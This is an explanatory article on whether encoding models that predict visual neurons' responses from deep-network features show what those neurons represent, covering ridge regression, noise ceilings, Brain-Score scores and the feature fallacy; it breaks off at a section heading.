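# Whether models that predict neural responses show what neurons represent

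## What is an encoding model, and what is it supposed to show?

An encoding model is a statistical model that predicts a neuron's activity from properties of the stimulus an animal is seeing, hearing or touching. Neuroscientists fit these models to brain recordings and judge them by how well they predict responses to new stimuli. In vision research the stimuli are mostly images, and the best models now use image properties computed by deep neural networks, the kind of software that recognises objects in photographs. When a model predicts well, researchers often say that the neuron represents a particular thing, such as an edge or a face. Neuroscientists and philosophers disagree about whether accurate prediction supports that claim, and the same disagreement arises over artificial neurons in AI systems.

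### One neuron, many images

Suppose an experimenter places an electrode beside a single cell in the primary visual cortex (V1), where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. The electrode picks up the cell's spikes, the brief electrical pulses it sends to other cells. The experimenter shows a thousand images, each for a fraction of a second, and counts the spikes in response to each. The number of spikes per second is the cell's firing rate. An encoding model predicts this firing rate from the image.

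Most of each image makes no difference to the cell, because light can influence its firing only within its receptive field, a region of the retina or of the visual scene. The physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described such fields in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (1959), and took the work much further in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex* (1962), with recordings from 303 cells in anaesthetised cats. They classed 233 of the cells as "simple". A simple cell's field has regions where light raises the firing and regions where light suppresses it, side by side with straight boundaries between them. In one common arrangement, a narrow excitatory strip has an inhibitory flank on either side. A slit of light that just covers the strip makes such a cell fire strongly. Turning the slit by more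 than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it, because a tilted slit misses part of the strip and falls partly on the flanks. Light over the whole field had almost no effect, because excitation and inhibition nearly cancelled.

Using a map of these regions, Hubel and Wiesel could usually predict, at least qualitatively, how a simple cell would respond to any shape. This method was an encoding model without the arithmetic. It failed for another 70 cells, which they called "complex". One of these did not respond to round spots of any size but did respond to a horizontal slit, and the slit's exact position within the field was not critical. Adding up light over a map of excitatory and inhibitory regions cannot reproduce that behaviour, so a model of a complex cell has to start from something other than the brightness at each point.

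A further difficulty is that the same image does not produce the same response twice. *Amplification of Trial-to-Trial Response Variability by Neurons in Visual Cortex* reports that in V1 the variance of the firing rate across repeats grows roughly in proportion to its mean. The ratio is close to that of a Poisson process, in which the variance of the spike count equals its mean. A cell that averages 9 spikes per presentation would then have a standard deviation of 3, so it could easily fire 6 spikes on one trial and 12 on the next. Some cells vary more than others. *Cortical state contributions to neuronal response variability in the early visual cortex* analysed 154 neurons from cats shown the same natural movies repeatedly, and scored how far single trials departed from the average over trials. One example neuron scored 0.31 and another 0.87. Researchers call this variation noise, though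 some of it probably comes from the changing state of the cortex. It counts as noise here because the image does not determine it, so no model whose only input is the image can predict it.

### From an image to a predicted response

Write *x* for an image. A feature is any property of *x*, or any number computed from it, that can serve as a predictor. The encoding model first turns the image into a list of features, φ(*x*), and then takes a weighted sum:

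predicted response = *w* · φ(*x*) = *w*₁φ₁(*x*) + *w*₂φ₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₚφₚ(*x*)

A model of a simple cell might need only two features, the brightness in the central strip and the brightness in the flanks. If their weights are 3 and −3, the model predicts 30 spikes per second for a slit that puts 10 units of light on the strip and none on the flanks. For diffuse light, with 10 units on each, it predicts 0. The researcher fixes the features in advance and fits only the weights, separately for each neuron. The model's feature space consists of the features and all their weighted sums.

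Early models used hand-designed features such as Gabor filters, which are striped patches that fade towards their edges and closely resemble the receptive fields of simple cells. *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image-Neural Latent Representation Alignment* (2026) notes that recent work relies mainly on convolutional neural networks, usually a fixed network with a fitted readout on top.

A deep network consists of units, or artificial neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of outputs from the layer before, or of pixels in the first layer, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. In a convolutional network, many units in a layer apply the same small filter at different places in the image. Engineers set the network's internal weights by training it on a task such as naming the object in a photograph.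 The neuroscientist keeps those weights fixed, feeds in the image *x*, and reads off the activations of all the units in one chosen layer. That list is φ(*x*). If the layer has 10,000 units, each recorded neuron gets its own set of 10,000 fitted weights, *w*. The neural data are used only to fit *w*, not to build the features.

Researchers fit a weighted sum of a model's units to a neuron's responses, rather than looking for a single unit that behaves like the neuron, because the units need not correspond one to one with the cells that an electrode happens to pick up. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, treat this linear step as a stand-in for the sampling and averaging in any measurement of the brain.

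### Fitting the weights

The obvious way to choose *w* is to minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and recorded responses. With 10,000 weights and only 1,000 images this breaks down, because infinitely many choices of *w* fit the data equally well and most of them predict new responses badly. The Gallant Lab's *Understand ridge regression and hyperparameter selection*, a tutorial, sets out the usual remedy. Ridge regression minimises

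‖Φ*w* − *y*‖² + α‖*w*‖²

where *y* lists the recorded responses, each row of Φ holds the features of one image, and α is a positive number. The added term is a penalty on large weights. The solution is *w* = (ΦᵀΦ + α*I*)⁻¹Φᵀ*y*, where *I* is the identity matrix. Adding α along the diagonal keeps the matrix inversion stable when features are strongly correlated, at the price of pulling all the weights towards zero.

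A model with one feature shows how ridge regression shrinks weights. Suppose the squared feature values add up to 10, and the products of feature and response add up to 20. Ordinary least squares gives a weight of 20/10 = 2, while ridge regression with α = 10 gives 20/(10 + 10) = 1. If the model also includes an identical copy of the feature, least squares no longer has a unique solution. Weights of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 50 and −48 all make the same predictions, as does any other pair that adds up to 2. Ridge regression with a tiny α gives each copy a weight of just under 1, but this even split comes from the penalty rather than the neuron's responses. Real features are seldom exact copies, but they are often correlated, so Kriegeskorte and Douglas advise against reading a fitted weight as a measure of how much its feature contributes to the neural code.

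To choose α, the researcher fits the model on part of the training data with several candidate values (such as 0.1, 1, 10 and 100), scores each version on the rest, and keeps the value that predicts best. In cross-validation, the researcher repeats the fitting and scoring on different splits and keeps the value with the best average score.

### Held-out images and the noise ceiling

The model is then tested on images that were not used in any of the earlier steps. The researcher computes φ(*x*) for each held-out image, applies the fitted weights and compares the predictions with the recorded responses, usually by correlating them. The resulting score is the model's neural predictivity. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that testing on new recordings for the same images supports a claim only about those images, and that a claim about natural images in general requires a new sample of natural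 images.

A raw correlation is hard to interpret on its own. Schoppe, Harper and colleagues (2016) point out in *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models* that a value of 0.5 could come from an excellent model of a noisy neuron or a rather poor model of a steady one. Telling these apart requires the noise ceiling, the best score any model could reach given how much the responses vary across repeats.

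One way to estimate it is to show each test image many times, split the repeats into two halves, average the responses within each half, and correlate the two sets of averages. Call that correlation *r*. If the variance due to the images is *S* and the noise variance left in each half-average is *N*, then *r* = *S*/(*S* + *N*). Averaging over all the repeats cuts the noise variance to *N*/2. A perfect model has no noise of its own, so its correlation with the full average would be √(*S*/(*S* + *N*/2)), which works out as

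ceiling = √(2/(1 + 1/*r*))

*Deep neural networks explain spiking activity in auditory cortex* explains that the square root is there because noise affects both sides of a comparison between recordings, but only one side of a comparison between recordings and a model.

Now take two neurons, each with a raw correlation of 0.5 between prediction and average response.

| | Correlation between halves | Ceiling | Raw score | Raw score ÷ ceiling |
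|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy neuron | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Steady neuron | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.51 |

Squaring the last column gives the share of explainable variance that the model captures, which is about 75% for the noisy neuron and 26% for the steady one.

Laboratories estimate the ceiling in different ways. *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex* uses the response on each of 20 repeats to predict the average of the other 19. A ceiling estimated from single repeats is lower than one estimated from averages, so "80% of the ceiling" can mean different things in different papers.

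### Encoding and decoding

A decoding model works in the opposite direction, taking neural responses as input and predicting a property of the stimulus, such as whether a picture showed a cat or a dog. If its predictions on independent data are correct more often than expected by chance, the responses must contain some information that distinguishes the stimuli.

A decoder's success is easy to overinterpret. Kriegeskorte and Douglas imagine a decoder that learns to tell one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog. It should succeed with recordings from the retina, even though the retina has no category for cats, because any two different images produce different patterns of response there. To show that the responses separate cats from dogs in a way that a weighted sum can detect, the decoder would have to succeed on new cats and dogs. Even then, we wouldn't know whether the difference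 in responses came from the animals' ears or their eyes.

Models in either direction, from stimulus to response or from response to stimulus, can detect information. The direction matters when the model is supposed to describe what the brain computes. Light reaches the eye before the cortex responds, and an encoding model that starts from the pixels follows the same order, so it can be a candidate description of the processing in between. Good prediction alone does not make that description correct. Kriegeskorte and Douglas compare this to a significant linear correlation, which shows that two quantities depend on each other but not that the dependence is linear.

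### Predictable, informative, representing

Suppose a model predicts a V1 cell's responses to held-out photographs at 0.9 of the ceiling. This result directly supports only the claim that some computable rule, applied to the pixels, gives a good estimate of the cell's firing rate.

A different claim is that the response carries information about a particular feature. This means the two are statistically dependent, so learning the firing rate should change one's estimate of the feature. The claim is modest, and for any one cell it tends to be true of many features at once. For example, a cell that responds to vertical bars also carries information about tree trunks if enough of the photographs contain trees.

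Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, fitted encoding models to functional MRI recordings of people watching short film clips. These recordings measure activity in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain very many neurons. One model used only labels for the objects and actions on screen. It predicted held-out responses in areas that respond to categories such as faces and bodies, but also in early visual areas and areas sensitive to motion. When the researchers fitted the labels jointly with low-level measures of motion, the labels kept their predictive power only in the category areas. Objects and actions go along with characteristic patterns of movement, so the labels had carried information about motion. The first model did predict responses in early visual cortex, but this didn't show that early visual cortex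 represents kinds of object, and it took a second set of features to reveal the mistake in that inference.

The strongest claim is that the neuron represents the feature, meaning that its activity stands for the feature. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) discusses the classic edge-detecting cell of V1, whose response correlates with an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects in the world, and a small element of a texture. If carrying information about something were enough to represent it, the cell would represent all three at once. Some researchers, especially in machine learning, use the word this loosely, but Kriegeskorte and Douglas hold that activity represents something only if it has the function of conveying that information to other parts of the brain, which use it. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) offers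 four separate measures to help make such further conditions precise.

### The inference

Dupré la Tour and colleagues state the usual conclusion with some care. When a model succeeds in predicting activity somewhere in the brain, they infer that the activity there represents at least part of the information in the model's feature space. They then go a step further and treat the feature space that predicts a voxel best as the best hypothesis about the information represented there. Spelled out for a single neuron, and in its strong form, the reasoning is:

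1. An encoding model with features φ predicts the neuron's responses to held-out images well, close to the noise ceiling and better than the rival models tried.
2. If a model with features φ predicts that well, the neuron's responses depend on those features in particular.
3. If a neuron's responses depend on certain features in particular, the neuron represents them.
4. Therefore the neuron represents the features in φ.

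The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to reject a premise. Recordings can establish premise 1. Premise 2 may rest on a "feature fallacy", since a different set of features may yield the same predictions. Premise 3 depends on what representation is, which recordings can't settle.

People who study artificial networks reason in much the same way. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) urge them to use the methods of neuroscience, including encoding and decoding models, to work out what goes on inside AI systems. Their paper also uses "feature" to mean a meaningful representation inside the network, such as an ear detector, whereas in an encoding model the word means only a possible predictor. Anyone who reports finding a feature in the paper's sense is therefore already claiming that the network represents something.

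Artificial networks provide far better data than brains do. A researcher can record every unit, and the same input usually produces the same activations each time, so there is no trial-to-trial noise to correct for. That helps with premise 1. But a unit that responds to vertical bars will still respond to tree trunks, so even a perfect prediction of its activations would not show which of the two, if either, it represents.

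## How well do deep networks predict the firing of visual neurons?

The inference from prediction to representation starts with a model that predicts a neuron's responses to new images nearly as well as the noise allows. For decades nobody had such a model of the higher visual areas, and even in V1 the standard models did poorly on photographs. Deep networks improved predictions considerably between 2014 and 2019. The scores from those studies are now out of date, but neuroscientists still use the methods.

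### From hand-built filters to trained networks

A hand-built model of V1 starts with Gabor filters at many positions, orientations and stripe widths. The modeller then adds "energy" terms to cover complex cells, which respond to a bar wherever it falls in the receptive field. Each term squares the outputs of two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, then adds the results. As a striped pattern drifts across the field, one output follows a sine and the other a cosine, so the sum of their squares stays constant because sin² + cos² = 1.

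The signal passes from V1 through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the pathway that supports object recognition. Some IT cells respond to faces or chairs across a wide range of positions and sizes, and no one knew which filters to use to model them. Modellers tried combinations of Gabor filters and a layered model called HMAX, with limited success.

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, searched for the features instead of designing them. They showed two macaques 5,760 images of objects from eight categories, in varying positions, sizes and poses on unrelated backgrounds. Implanted electrode arrays recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4. Each site is one electrode, whose signal may combine spikes from several neighbouring cells, although the paper sometimes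 calls the sites neurons.

The researchers generated thousands of small convolutional networks. They measured how accurately each network sorted the images into the eight categories, and fitted a weighted sum of its outputs to the responses at each IT site. Networks that categorised better also tended to predict IT responses better. The correlation was 0.55 among networks with randomly drawn settings, and 0.78 among networks optimised for categorisation without any neural data.

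They then extended the trend with a larger four-layer network optimised on a separate set of objects and backgrounds. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median IT site, about twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below explained 51.7% in V4, compared with 34.1% for a model built from combinations of Gabor filters.

Yamins and colleagues tested whether IT sites signal only an object's category, in which case any good classifier would predict their responses. They fitted the responses using a hypothetical observer that knows every category label. The labels predicted IT better than chance but significantly worse than the network did, and they explained almost nothing in V4. The network's features therefore captured something in the responses besides category.

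The match between layers and areas suggested that later layers would best predict later areas. Güçlü and van Gerven (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations*, tested this in the human brain. They used functional MRI recordings of one person viewing 1,750 photographs for fitting and 120 for testing. For each voxel they fitted eight ridge regressions, one per layer of a recognition network, and assigned the voxel to the layer with the lowest cross-validation error. Only 13% of the 25,915 voxels passed their test for better-than-chance prediction. Among these, the average assigned layer was 1.8 in V1, 2.3 in V2, 3.0 in V4 and 4.9 in LOC, an object-selective region further along the pathway. The raw correlation between prediction and response was 0.51 in V1 and 0.30 in both V4 and LOC, though differences in noise between voxels may explain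 part of the drop.

Whether higher layers best predict higher visual areas depends on what the network has learned. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared networks trained on many different tasks. In most of them, the layer that best predicted V4 was higher than the one that best predicted V1. But the same layer was best for both areas when the network had learned to find edges, solve jigsaws or locate vanishing points, and also when its weights were random, so having many layers is not enough to produce the ordering.

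### Features learned from a task, or from the neurons

These models all take their features from a network trained on a task such as naming objects. Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, call this the goal-driven approach and contrast it with a data-driven one, in which researchers train the whole network on neural recordings. A data-driven model needs no assumption about what vision is for, but it needs more data because the same recordings have to determine both the features and the weights on them. To reduce the amount of data needed, modellers give all the neurons one shared set of convolutional layers, with separate final weights for each neuron. This is reasonable in V1, where many cells perform much the same computation at different places in the image.

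Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg (2017), in *Using deep learning to reveal the neural code for images*, applied the data-driven approach to a very small dataset, the responses of 355 V1 neurons in anaesthetised macaques to 270 photographs, each shown 20 times. On held-out photographs, the predicted and recorded firing rates correlated at 0.56 on average, where a perfect model would have reached about 0.85. For 54 neurons (15%), the prediction came within 10% of the maximum possible for that neuron. Premise 1 of the inference does not hold for the other 85%. It looks nearly secure for the 54, although each test used only a fifth of the 270 photographs.

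Cadena and colleagues compared both kinds of model with the older ones on the same 166 V1 neurons, recorded from two awake macaques. The monkeys saw 1,450 photographs and a set of textures synthesised from them. For the goal-driven model, they tried all sixteen convolutional layers of VGG-19, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and found that the fifth predicted the neurons' responses best.

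| Model | Source of its features | Explainable variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Linear filter with one nonlinear step | Pixels | 16.3% |
| Gabor filters with energy terms | Designed by hand | 45.6% |
| Three-layer convolutional network | Trained on the neurons | 49.8% |
| VGG-19, fifth layer | Trained on object recognition | 51.6% |

The hand-built filters explained only six percentage points less of the explainable variance than the best network, which missed almost half of it. The differences between VGG-19's layers are stronger evidence for depth, since its first layer explained only 31%. The fifth layer still gave the best result overall when the researchers rescaled the images to check that receptive field size wasn't responsible. V1 seems to perform more nonlinear steps than a Gabor filter and a squaring.

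The VGG-based model did equally well when fitted to a fifth of the images, while the data-driven model got clearly worse. But the VGG-based model has about 25,600 weights per neuron, and without penalties on those weights, the same features explained 33% of the variance instead of 52%. Such scores therefore depend heavily on the fitting method as well as the features.

Data-driven models can now be fitted to much larger datasets. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* fitted convolutional models to 14,504 reliably responding V1 neurons from six mice, using between 32,440 and 52,868 images.

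### How Brain-Score grades a network

Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019), in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*, presented Brain-Score, a public benchmark for comparing the growing number of candidate networks. It ranks them by how well they predict macaque recordings and primate behaviour. Its IT test uses 168 recording sites. According to *How are linear representations learned?* (2026), 110 of the sites in the public data come from one monkey and 58 from another. Each image showed a single object pasted on a natural background, and the monkeys saw it for a tenth of a second. The recorded response is the average firing from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the image appeared.

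The 2019 version used 2,560 images. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, set out the procedure with 3,200:

1. Run the 3,200 images through the network and store the activations of one chosen layer.
2. Split the images into ten folds of 320. Set one fold aside and use the other 2,880 images for fitting.
3. Fit a linear map from activations to responses by partial least squares with 25 components. This method replaces the thousands of activations with 25 weighted sums of them, chosen so that they vary as closely as possible with the responses, and predicts the responses from those 25 numbers. It prevents overfitting by limiting the number of predictors, where ridge regression penalises large weights.
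4. Predict the responses to the 320 held-out images, and correlate prediction with recording at each site. This gives 168 correlations.
5. Take the median of the 168. Repeat with each fold held out in turn, and average the ten medians.
6. Divide by the noise ceiling, which is 0.82 for these data.

In symbols, with *r*ⱼ,f for the correlation at site *j* in fold *f*:

score = (1/0.82) × (1/10) × Σ_f median_j(*r*ⱼ,f)

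If the ten medians average 0.59, the score is 0.59/0.82 = 0.72. Squaring this gives a share of variance of about 52%. The score is also a median, so half the sites score lower. A high score for the area therefore doesn't establish premise 1 for any particular site.

The ceiling may also be too low. *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023) reports that Brain-Score's method estimates it by splitting the repeats into halves, correlating them, and applying the Spearman-Brown correction, which turns a correlation *r* between halves into 2*r*/(1 + *r*). The corrected figure estimates how well the average over all repeats would correlate with a second average of the same size. A model has no noise of its own, so its ceiling is the square root of that figure. If 0.82 is the corrected value, the ceiling should be √0.82, or about 0.91, and a perfect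 model would score 0.91/0.82, or about 1.1. A network with a score of 0.72 would then be at 0.65 of the real limit and would explain about 42% of the explainable variance, not 52%.

The estimate of the noise ceiling matters a good deal for judging how much remains unexplained, but it doesn't change how networks rank on one dataset, because every network's score is divided by the same ceiling. In *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) analysed four common estimators mathematically and in simulations, and compared the results with fMRI and EEG data. They found that existing methods set the ceiling too low in various settings, which makes models look closer to the true ceiling than they are.

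### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Progress on the older IT recordings has been slow. Huang and colleagues tested seven network architectures with the same procedure. The scores were within about 0.07 of one another, and all were below 0.72. That corresponds to at most 52% of the explainable variance, or about 42% with the stricter ceiling, while Yamins and colleagues reported 48.5% in 2014. The figures aren't directly comparable because the image sets and fitting methods differ, but they don't suggest a large advance in twelve years.

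Scores on newer recordings are higher. The THINGS Ventral Stream Spiking Dataset (TVSD, 2025) contains the pooled spiking around each electrode in V1, V4 and IT of two macaques that viewed 22,248 photographs of objects. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports a median noise ceiling of 0.71 for the dataset's IT sites in one monkey and 0.83 in the other, based on 100 test images that each monkey saw about 30 times.

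Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, evaluated more than 600 networks on eight datasets, including TVSD. Averaged over monkeys and areas, the TVSD score was 0.801 of the ceiling with an ordinary weighted sum as the readout, and 0.846 with an attention readout, which first determines which parts of the layer to use for each image. Squaring these scores gives roughly 64% and 72% of the explainable variance, leaving about 28 to 36% unexplained. Some of the attention readout's advantage may come from computation that the readout itself adds. On human recordings, the best scores ranged from 0.72 for one fMRI dataset to 0.26 for one dataset of EEG, which measures electrical activity at the scalp.

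Better features probably account for only part of the difference in scores between 2014 and TVSD. Gokce and colleagues found that larger networks and more training images raise the score only up to a plateau, where very different networks score similarly. Training the network partly on neural data added at most about 0.02. The largest gains came from fitting the readout to more recorded responses, with each doubling of the number of images adding a roughly constant amount. TVSD has several times as many images for fitting the readout as the Brain-Score IT test. But the curve fitted to the TVSD scores levels off a little above 0.9, so even with unlimited recordings, a weighted sum of these features would miss up to a fifth of the explainable variance.

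The plateau also qualifies the link that Yamins and colleagues discovered between recognition performance and prediction. Kubilius and colleagues had already found that the link weakens in more accurate networks. Among networks that correctly named fewer than 70% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard recognition test, accuracy correlated with overall Brain-Score at 0.90. Above 70%, they found no significant correlation. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) bases the claim in its title on the scores of 135 networks on two parts of IT. The wider comparison by Gokce and colleagues supports a milder conclusion, that more accurate networks still predict slightly better on average but the gains have almost run out.

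Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) report more optimistic results in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*. They trained a network to predict video frames, using 868 hours of footage recorded from young children's point of view, and tested it on macaque recordings from TVSD and on human fMRI. They report that the network's early layers reach the noise ceiling for early visual areas, and its deeper layers reach it for later areas. This is hard to reconcile with average scores of 0.80 to 0.85 on the same macaque recordings. Differences in how each group estimates the ceiling, and in what counts as reaching it, could explain much of the gap.

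### What the researchers took their fits to show

Yamins and colleagues drew a conclusion mainly about how the responses of IT and V4 arose. They proposed that selection for good recognition, acting on a layered architecture, shaped these responses, and they contrasted this kind of explanation with the older search for the geometric shapes each neuron is tuned to. Their proposal could be right even if no IT neuron represents any feature of their network.

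Güçlü and van Gerven made a claim about content when they wrote that successive areas "code for increasingly complex stimulus features", which they matched with the features in successive layers of their network. This inference goes directly from premise 1 to the conclusion. Their own results make the match hard to specify for a single voxel. When they fitted feature maps (each the output of one filter at every position in the image) one at a time, they found no voxel that only one map could predict accurately.

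In *Neural Encoding and Decoding with Deep Learning for Dynamic Natural Vision*, Wen, Shi and colleagues (2016) recorded brain activity in three people watching film clips. A recognition network predicted activity across nearly the whole visual cortex, though less well outside the object-recognition pathway. They called the network an "all-in-one model of the visual cortex". They also used the fitted models to picture the pixel patterns that drive each voxel, and said the pictures revealed what each location represents.

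Kindel and colleagues wrote that their network "represents the neural visual code for many neurons". Strictly, this means that the network represents the code, and it leaves open what the neurons represent. Their first title was about revealing the neural code, but the later journal version is called *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images*.

Kubilius and colleagues included predictivity in the design criteria for their network "so that it is a mechanistic model of the brain", and called the network the current best model of the object-recognition pathway. Aw and colleagues say that the match between network layers and brain areas supports a "mechanistic mapping". Gokce and colleagues, however, write that "improved predictivity alone does not establish mechanistic correspondence". Martin Schrimpf, a lead author of the 2019 paper by Kubilius and colleagues, is also an author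 of the Gokce paper. The later position is better supported, because two different mechanisms that produce the same responses would correlate equally well with the recordings.

Cadena and colleagues said that features learned for object recognition explain V1 computation better than any earlier filter bank. They also admitted that their best models lack a concise, intuitive description. On average, 20 of the 256 feature maps in the best VGG-19 layer accounted for 82% of the strength of a neuron's fitted weights. If a V1 neuron represents the features that predict it, it represents a weighted mixture of about 20 feature maps, and the only description of that mixture the fit provides is the list of weights.

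## Does a good fit show that a neuron encodes the model's features?

The claim that a V1 neuron encodes the 20 or so feature maps in Cadena and colleagues' best model relies on premise 2, the step from predicting a neuron's responses well to concluding that they depend on the model's features in particular. *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* takes the same step when it equates identifying the information represented in a brain area with finding the features that predict its activity. Kriegeskorte and Douglas call this reasoning the feature fallacy, a name they take from the neuroscientist Jörn Diedrichsen. They object on mathematical grounds that other features, with quite different descriptions, make exactly the same predictions.

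### The same predictions from different features

Suppose a cell's response to any image is 3*f*₁ + *f*₂, where *f*₁ measures the strength of vertical edges in its receptive field and *f*₂ the strength of horizontal edges. Another modeller might start from two other measurements:

*g*₁ = (*f*₁ + *f*₂)/√2

*g*₂ = (*f*₁ − *f*₂)/√2

The first measures edge strength overall, and the second measures how far vertical edges outweigh horizontal ones. Solving for the original features gives *f*₁ = (*g*₁ + *g*₂)/√2 and *f*₂ = (*g*₁ − *g*₂)/√2, so

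3*f*₁ + *f*₂ = (4/√2)*g*₁ + (2/√2)*g*₂ ≈ 2.83*g*₁ + 1.41*g*₂

For an image with *f*₁ = 4 and *f*₂ = 2, the first model predicts 12 + 2 = 14. The second has *g*₁ ≈ 4.24 and *g*₂ ≈ 1.41, and also predicts 14. The two models make the same prediction for every image, including images the cell has never been shown, so held-out scores can't be used to distinguish "vertical and horizontal" from "overall and difference".

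The same trick works for any number of features. Let Φ have one row per image and one column per feature, and let *A* be any invertible square matrix. Since *AA*⁻¹ is the identity,

Φ*w* = (Φ*A*)(*A*⁻¹*w*)

The columns of Φ*A* are the new features, each a weighted sum of the old ones, and the entries of *A*⁻¹*w* are the new weights. There are infinitely many choices of *A*.

One might hope that fitting would still favour the right features, but it doesn't. Gardner and Liu (2019), in *Inverted Encoding Models Reconstruct an Arbitrary Model Response, Not the Stimulus*, work through the algebra for ordinary least squares. If the original fit gives *ŵ* = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ*y*, the fit with the new features gives

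(*A*ᵀΦᵀΦ*A*)⁻¹*A*ᵀΦᵀ*y* = *A*⁻¹(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ*y* = *A*⁻¹*ŵ*

For new images with features Φ′, the prediction is Φ′*AA*⁻¹*ŵ* = Φ′*ŵ*, exactly as before.

Premise 2 is therefore false as stated. A good fit shows only that the cell's response is close to some weighted sum of the features. This still rules out a lot. For instance, no weighted sum of pixel brightnesses behaves like a complex cell, and no choice of *A* changes this, because a weighted sum of weighted sums of pixels is itself a weighted sum of pixels. A good fit is thus evidence about the feature space, and the model's individual features are only one of many ways to describe that space.

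### What a penalty on the weights can settle

The penalty in ridge regression doesn't favor either description in the example above. The squared weights add up to 3² + 1² = 10 in the first description and 8 + 2 = 10 in the second, so the penalty is the same and ridge regression fits both equally well. This holds whenever *A* only rotates or reflects the axes, because rotations and reflections don't change the length of the weight vector.

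Ridge regression does distinguish descriptions that stretch or skew the axes. With *h*₁ = *f*₁ + *f*₂ and *h*₂ = *f*₂, the cell's response changes from 3*f*₁ + *f*₂ to 3*h*₁ − 2*h*₂, and the sum of the squared weights rises from 10 to 13. Dividing *f*₁ by ten instead raises its weight to 30 and the sum to 901. The penalty then shrinks the fit differently, which can also change the held-out score.

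Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte, in *Representational models*, explain what this difference amounts to. Call a neuron's list of responses to all the images its response profile. Using a ridge penalty is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any data, that the weights come from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, with the same spread for every feature. Features and assumption together predict which response profiles should be common among the neurons and which rare. Up to a scale factor, one table sums up that prediction:

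*G* = ΦΦᵀ

Each entry of *G* measures how far neurons that respond to one image should also respond to another. Replacing Φ with Φ*A* gives Φ*AA*ᵀΦᵀ, which equals *G* whenever *A* is a rotation. So a ridge model is a hypothesis about *G*, and feature sets with the same *G* give the same hypothesis.

The two pairs of features needn't look alike. Suppose that *f*₁ and *f*₂ are uncorrelated across images, with variances of 4 and 1. Then *g*₁ and *g*₂ each have a variance of 2.5, and they correlate at 0.6. A theory with two independent features, one stronger than the other, predicts the same distribution of response profiles as a theory with two overlapping features of equal strength.

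A sparsity penalty, such as the lasso, breaks the tie. The lasso penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, which is 4 in the first description and 4.24 in the second, so it selects vertical and horizontal edges. For a second cell whose response is 2*f*₁ + 2*f*₂, or equivalently 2.83*g*₁, the sums are 4 and 2.83, so it selects overall edge strength. Both selections rest on the idea that neurons depend on few features, an assumption that came from the modeller and not from the recordings.

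Recordings of many cells could in principle support the claim that neurons encode a model's features, if single neurons turn out to line up with particular axes. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, point out that real response profiles may seldom follow a Gaussian distribution, in which case *G* does not fully describe them. They compare a population in which each neuron prefers one of two stimuli with another in which each neuron prefers its own mixture of the two. Both can have the same *G*, so comparing ridge models cannot distinguish them, even though the recordings differ.

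The 20 feature maps in Cadena and colleagues' model are likewise counted along VGG-19's own axes. One description of the cell that responds as 2*f*₁ + 2*f*₂ uses two features, and the other uses one.

### Binary numbers predicted from decimal digits

So far the rival features have been exact rewritings of one another. A simulation shows that a model can also predict new responses using features only loosely related to whatever produces those responses.

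The "stimuli" are the whole numbers from 0 to 99,999. The simulated brain represents each number in binary, as a pattern of 17 zeros and ones, and each binary digit stands for one voxel. The model's features are the number's five decimal digits. Linear regression fits each binary digit as a weighted sum of the decimal digits on 90% of the numbers, then predicts the patterns for the remaining 10,000. Each test number gets a percentile rank for how close its predicted pattern is to its own true pattern, compared with the true patterns of the other test numbers. A perfect model would score 1 and guessing would average 0.5. The decimal model averaged 0.7, well above chance.

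The highest binary digit is 1 when the number is at least 65,536. The first decimal digit nearly determines this, and a weighted sum of the decimal digits captures about 68% of the binary digit's variance. The lowest binary digit is 1 when the number is odd. The last decimal digit determines this completely, but odd and even alternate as that digit rises, so a weighted sum captures only about 3% of the variance.

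The simulated brain was designed to contain no decimal digits. The simulation therefore shows that features can predict responses to new stimuli better than chance even if the brain doesn't use them. A systematic relation between two ways of writing numbers was enough for the prediction to succeed.

It doesn't refute the more demanding inference that starts from premise 1. The simulated responses had no noise, so the ceiling was 1, and anyone who insisted on a score near the ceiling would have rejected the decimal model. *Practices and pitfalls in inferring neural representations* goes somewhat further, with three simulations in which accuracy was high even though the model's features and the simulated brain differed systematically in their geometry and dimensions. The predictions also had systematic errors, which a careful modeller could look for. A change of basis leaves the predictions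 identical, so no such check can detect it.

### Getting the modeller's own channels back

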